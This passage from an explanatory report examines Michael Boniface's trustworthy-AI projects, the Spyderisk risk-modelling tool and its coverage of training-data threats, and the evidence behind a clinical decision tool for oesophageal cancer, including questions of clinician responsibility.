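The published chain leaves out one way that validation could fail. If the hospital checks the model against records from the same faulty import program, the model's outputs will match the wrong labels and it will pass. The knowledge base treats test data as a separate asset, so it should be possible to add this failure, for instance by making the control depend on the integrity of the test data.

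The chain can also begin much earlier. Spyderisk already included many threats to ordinary data, and these now apply to training data too. An attacker who tricks an employee by email, gets into a server and alters the records would set off the same four steps. A hospital's security staff might follow that attack only as far as the database, and its data scientists might start from the data set and assume it was sound, so neither group would see the whole route from the email to a missed glucose warning.

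This first extension covers only accuracy and fairness in machine learning. It includes biased training data and users who maliciously alter a model's inputs. It leaves out explainability and transparency, two of the three qualities F-TRAIDS had named as examples. The authors plan to add more qualities and other types of AI.

### What F-TRAIDS promised and what can be found

According to the University of Southampton, F-TRAIDS was to produce open-source software and knowledge models, demonstrations on representative AI systems, a workshop, a video, a publication on modelling trustworthiness risks, and a roadmap for an open community. The university describes the knowledge models and methodology as already developed, but the project's list of research outputs is empty.

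The team released a version of the software as *Spyderisk System Modeller Tool* (2024) that March, and anyone may use and change the code. But this is the general tool, most of which is older than F-TRAIDS. The main repositories that Spyderisk lists on GitHub are the application, a set of installation tools, a connector for Python programs and the knowledge base for computer networks, and none is a knowledge base for AI.

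Such a knowledge base probably hadn't been finished. In 2024 Phillips and colleagues wrote that they were still developing the parts on threats to and from AI. A year later Senior and Taylor described the existing knowledge base as mainly about cybersecurity and their own additions as initial work. F-TRAIDS may have produced early models that contributed to Senior and Taylor's, but there is no public record of this.

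The 2024 paper comes closest to the promised publication. It acknowledges funding from the Hub, but it doesn't name F-TRAIDS and it concerns a steel mill rather than an AI system. The roadmap has a better match in the Spyderisk Open Project, which began in 2023 with Boniface among its lead researchers. Its *Project overview* invites outsiders to contribute and states that in mid-2024 the software was "only working in quite specific circumstances". There is no obvious trace of the workshop, the video or the AI demonstrations. F-TRAIDS had only five months for all this, and it was described as "foundations".

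### How much is the answer worth?

Phillips and colleagues argue that manual assessments are subjective and incomplete, and soon go out of date because organisations often repeat them only once a year. The steel mill example supports the point about completeness, since few analysts would identify 871 threats from 13 assets unaided, but it doesn't show that a good team would have missed anything important. The researchers planned to compare Spyderisk with CORAS, an established method that relies more on the analyst, but no results seem to be public.

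They are less convincing on subjectivity. Spyderisk needs fewer judgements than a manual assessment, but its answers still depend on them. If the analyst had rated the mill's staff as highly astute, the email attack would have started at Low instead of Medium. Relying on judgement is normal in the field. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that risk assessors generally choose a likelihood score from evidence, expert judgement and experience, without a statistical formula. Spyderisk at least records the assumptions, so a colleague who disagrees can change one and run the calculation again.

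AI makes the judgements harder. A glucose model that misses 2% of lows is much better than one that misses 8%, but on a scale with tenfold steps the two could easily get the same level. Impact is also a problem because the analyst sets it according to the harm to the business. A model that is unfair to a small group of patients might do them serious harm while costing the company very little. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports a related criticism of the EU's AI law by three Oxford researchers, who thought that managing risks would not be enough to create trust and wanted a more participatory approach. The F-TRAIDS plan does not mention asking the people affected to set the impact levels, though the software would allow it.

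Missing threats are more serious than doubtful levels, because nobody can see them in the results. Phillips and colleagues call their assessments complete "within the limits of the model", and those limits are still narrow for AI. The threats that Senior and Taylor describe do not include data drift, for instance, so a hospital whose only problem was drift could get a reassuring report. Public catalogues of attacks on AI, such as MITRE ATLAS, could fill some of the gaps, but not this one, because drift happens without an attacker. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) notes that ATLAS is not itself an assessment method, but Spyderisk could supply one.

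There is little evidence from real failures. The steel mill is one case, and the researchers built their model from a report of the attack, so they knew what Spyderisk should find. The report had no information on how the attackers got from the office network to the plant, and suggested a probable route based on similar cases. For that step, Spyderisk's result matched only an expert guess. The training-data chain has not been tested even in this way.

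THEMIS 5.0 may provide better evidence, since it includes trials in healthcare, ports and journalism. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work for two of its partners, write that the project is making Spyderisk's explanations clearer to users, but they give no figures on whether its warnings were right. A stronger test would be to give analysts the original design of an AI system that later failed, without telling them how it failed. Some would use Spyderisk and others would work by hand, and the researchers could then see which group put the real cause near the top of its list of risks.

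## How does Boniface treat trust, assurance and responsibility?

Boniface has said little in public about what trust, assurance and responsibility mean to him. His most direct comment on the TAS programme is one sentence in the brochure for the 2024 showcase. The projects he led are more informative, but they show his methods more than his opinions, and colleagues shared the work.

### What he has said

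In the TAS Hub brochure, Boniface listed four kinds of progress: greater acceptance of autonomy in healthcare, regulation to safeguard AI, new ways to engage the public in research, and more creative opportunities for disabled people. In his view, the programme had shown that autonomous systems can make people's lives better, include more people in society and "contribute to a productive economy".

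He cited no figures or studies, which is normal in a welcome note. The rest of the brochure supports some of his claims better than others. Its examples of inclusion are the musical robot Jess+ and the robotic wheelchairs. On health, it mostly gives aims. On regulation, the programme included a panel with government officials, but the brochure mentions no rule that the research changed. The economic claim has the least support, with no figures for jobs, sales or savings. On the same page, Ramchurn more cautiously called the showcase a window into "early results" and invited people to point out gaps.

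Boniface's term "acceptance" is closer to trust than to trustworthiness. He has long treated acceptance as something to measure. According to his University of Southampton profile, his trials of new digital services gathered evidence of "performance, acceptance and feasibility". Acceptance is a sensible test for a mixed-reality ski competition, since people who dislike it can stop taking part, but it is a weaker test for a medical model, because patients may accept one without being able to tell that it is wrong.

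The profile describes his interest as "human centred AI and trust/trustworthiness of AI systems", but does not define these terms or explain how trust differs from trustworthiness. The only passage in his own words is about quickly turning ideas into benefits for partners.

It is hard to find an interview or article in which Boniface explains his view of trust. *Michael Boniface*, a biography from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, covers only his posts and research interests. RUSI's *Trusting Machines?* describes a conference that RUSI and the Hub held in summer 2021 on what healthcare and security could learn from each other. Boniface may have spoken there.

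### A position implied by his projects

COTADS and F-TRAIDS suggest the view that people come to trust a system by helping to design it, that assurance comes from an explicit model of what could go wrong, and that responsibility requires decisions an investigator can trace and identifiable people who made them. This is an interpretation of the projects, and Boniface does not appear to have put it this way himself.

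He has also worked on AI to support hospital discharge. In a hypothetical example, a hospital wants a model that suggests which patients are ready to go home. Nurses, patients and carers would try an early version in a notebook, and a nurse might notice that it doesn't account for whether anyone at home can help. An analyst would then model the system in Spyderisk and might find that a delay in test results could make patients look healthier than they are. If someone went home too soon and fell ill, a provenance record would show what data the model had used, who had approved its settings, and which doctor had agreed to the discharge.

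The COTADS notebook study is the best evidence for the first part. It showed that patients and carers could discuss and criticise a model, but not that they would trust the finished product more or that it would deserve their trust.

The second part is the most developed, since Spyderisk is working software with a published method. Boniface has applied similar thinking outside AI safety. His profile lists "semi-automated privacy risk assessment" for sharing health data across borders to study rare diseases. A risk model is only part of assurance. It can identify a useful control, but somebody still has to check that the hospital installed it and that it works.

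Responsibility is the least developed of the three. As far as the published work shows, COTADS's only contribution to it was a plan for provenance records. The qualities F-TRAIDS was meant to protect, such as explainability, may help an investigator but do not determine who should be held responsible for a failure. Spyderisk can estimate how likely an employee is to open a malicious attachment, but it does not determine whether the employee, the manager or the email supplier should be held responsible for the damage.

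### Accountability in healthcare

Other people in the TAS programme studied responsibility more directly. At the showcase, Stuart Anderson of Edinburgh chaired a session on whether the people accountable for healthcare AI have the knowledge and skills to manage its weaknesses. Anderson and Zoe Porter of York also took part in another on how to attribute responsibility when healthcare uses AI. Christopher Duckworth, the first author of the COTADS glucose paper, was in both sessions, so Boniface's centre contributed to this work, but the brochure lists Boniface in neither.

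Porter, Ryan and Habli explain that if a system can harm people without any human input, there may be a "responsibility gap", meaning that nobody is clearly responsible for the harm. One practical answer is to keep a human in the loop, but the nearest human may then take an unfair share of the blame for a failure they had little power to foresee or prevent.

Yan Jia, Ibrahim Habli and other researchers make a similar argument about medicine in *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*. They warn that the usual arrangement can reduce clinicians to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving them legally accountable for the decision.

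This is a difficulty for the third part of the position. In the discharge example, the provenance record would show that a particular doctor clicked "agree", but it might not show that the doctor had forty patients to see that morning or that nobody had explained when the model was unreliable. Better traceability could then worsen the unfairness by providing clear evidence against the person with the least control. To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator would also need to know who set the workload, who knew about the model's weaknesses, and who had the power to switch it off.

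### Is more trust always better?

Responsible AI UK, the successor programme led by Ramchurn, returned to these subjects in a joint paper with the European Trustworthy AI Association. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on the TAS programme and a workshop held that April. Boniface is not among its writers or the listed participants.

The paper separates trust from trustworthiness more clearly than Boniface's profile does. It follows the international standards body ISO in defining trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that others can demonstrate, verify and measure. Trust is partly emotional, depends on the setting and changes over time. A clinic might reasonably trust the COTADS glucose model for people aged 14 to 24, the age group it was trained on, but not for 70-year-olds.

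The paper gives some support to both of Boniface's projects. It credits the Hub with showing that designing AI with experts in the field makes it more trustworthy and usable, but says the effect of co-design on trustworthiness needs more evaluation. It also finds that checking AI systems takes too much manual effort and favours more automation, which was the aim of F-TRAIDS. However, it states that connecting principles to measurable factors "remains a human task", to be done case by case, which is a reason to doubt that a general knowledge base could ever do all of this work.

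Responsible Ai UK also questions whether more trust is always better. It recommends "calibrated trust", in which people understand when to rely on a system and when to be sceptical. By that standard, the greater acceptance that Boniface praised in 2024 is good only where the systems are trustworthy. He might well agree, but his praise was one sentence in a brochure, which is not enough to show whether he does.

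### Whose was the oesophageal cancer tool?

It would be easy to credit Boniface with other people's work, such as a tool for choosing treatment for oesophageal (food pipe) cancer. The Hub helped to fund the tool, Southampton researchers built it, and his own centre lists a related project.

That project was to prepare scans and tissue slides for later use in the tool, according to the IT Innovation Centre's page *Imaging predictors of Oesophageal Cancer MDT patient outcomes*, which lists no staff. Navamayooran Thavanesan, who worked on the tool for a PhD, represented the project in Riley's podcast episode *TAS for Health and Social Care*. The surgeon Tim Underwood led the wider research, according to University Hospital Southampton's *Machine learning to assist oesophageal cancer surgeons* (2022).

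The main paper on the tool has 17 authors, including Thavanesan, Underwood, the radiologist Ganesh Vigneswaran and Ramchurn. Boniface is not among them or in the acknowledgements. He may have helped with the imaging project through his centre, but there is no public sign that he helped build the tool.

A hospital's multidisciplinary team of surgeons, cancer doctors and other specialists normally decides on treatment. These teams have often had only two or three minutes per patient. In *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool*, Thavanesan, Naiseh and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the team's decision. The first model predicts whether the team would choose surgery alone, chemotherapy before surgery, chemoradiotherapy before surgery, or palliative care, which aims to control the disease or its symptoms without curing it. If the prediction is palliative care, a second model predicts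 which of five palliative options the team would choose, and a third estimates survival.

The researchers trained the models on 953 patients from Southampton and tested them on 978 from Oxford. This was a stronger test than the COTADS glucose model had, because the Oxford patients came from a different hospital and were noticeably fitter. For the first decision, all three algorithms had an average AUROC of about 0.89 in Oxford, close to their results in Southampton. The palliative treatment model was less reliable, and its AUROC fell from about 0.80 in Southampton to between 0.71 and 0.74 in Oxford. The survival estimates were accurate for about the first 12 months.

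These scores measure agreement with doctors. A model could score well by repeating a team's mistakes, and a good score does not mean that patients would live longer or better. The researchers chose this target because specialists have not agreed on how to measure the best decision. As a result, the models learn local habits. Southampton used chemoradiotherapy more than Oxford did, and the models predicted it less well there than the other three outcomes.

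### What clinicians said about relying on it

The team interviewed clinicians and held workshops with a group of 17 that included doctors, computer scientists and patient representatives. One clinician wanted to know how the AI reached its decisions before trusting it. Another worried that doctors would become "too dependent on it", and a third worried that junior staff would lose skills. One asked, "Who's responsible if AI makes a mistake?"

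*Health care professionals’ perceptions of machine learning based clinical decision support systems*, by Webb, Thavanesan and colleagues, reports a survey with usable responses from 60 clinicians in the UK and Ireland. The 33 who rated their likelihood of using such a tool gave a median of 75 out of 100, but their answers ranged from 0 to 100.

The survey also compared the clinicians' stated priorities with an earlier version of the model, trained on 893 patients. Age ranked third in the model but ninth among clinicians. It may influence doctors more than they realise, or partly stand in for frailty. More than 97% of clinicians considered dementia important, yet it barely affected the model, probably because only about ten patients had it. Patient preference was important to 88% of clinicians but absent from the model, because the team often doesn't know it when first discussing a case.

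The developers responded to several of the worries. The tool explains each recommendation, and for lists of patients, a traffic-light system shows doctors which recommendations the tool is least confident about. The doctors discuss those patients first, then do some "sense-checking" of the others. This saves time, but it depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Thavanesan and colleagues report calibration curves for survival but not for the treatment recommendations. A model trained on data from only ten people with dementia might give a confident recommendation for another that takes almost no account of the dementia. The team plans to add warnings for such cases.

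They addressed responsibility with a disclaimer telling first-time users that the human remains responsible for the decision. This is clear, but close to the arrangement that the "liability sinks" article warns about, in which the doctor gives a quick sense check and takes all the blame. The tool had not yet been trialled in live use, so nobody knew how often doctors would overrule a confident recommendation.

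### The Hub's advice to government

The Hub took a different position on responsibility in *AI regulation*, its 2023 response to a government consultation. It argued that existing law was not enough to allocate responsibility for AI. It wanted responsibility settled before anyone adopts a system, and proposed that the parties share it and pool the risk. It also wanted independent assurance, ongoing monitoring, and a simple way to report harm from AI, like the Yellow Card scheme for side effects of medicines. Ramchurn was an author of both this response and the paper on the cancer tool. The two are compatible, since a disclaimer has to work under current law and the response asked for changes to that law.

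Boniface is not among the 14 people who wrote this response, so it does not establish his own position. Nor is he among the six who wrote the Hub's evidence to the Competition and Markets Authority on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many different products. In that evidence, *AI Foundation Models*, Krook, Anderson and colleagues (2023) accused large companies of using "the rhetoric of existential threat" to lobby for rules that would keep smaller competitors out. But they also warned that a flaw in one model could make many products fail at once, and that stepping in only when a danger appears may be too late.

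Boniface does not seem to have commented publicly on the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, so it is unclear whether he shares his colleagues' suspicion of talk about existential threats.
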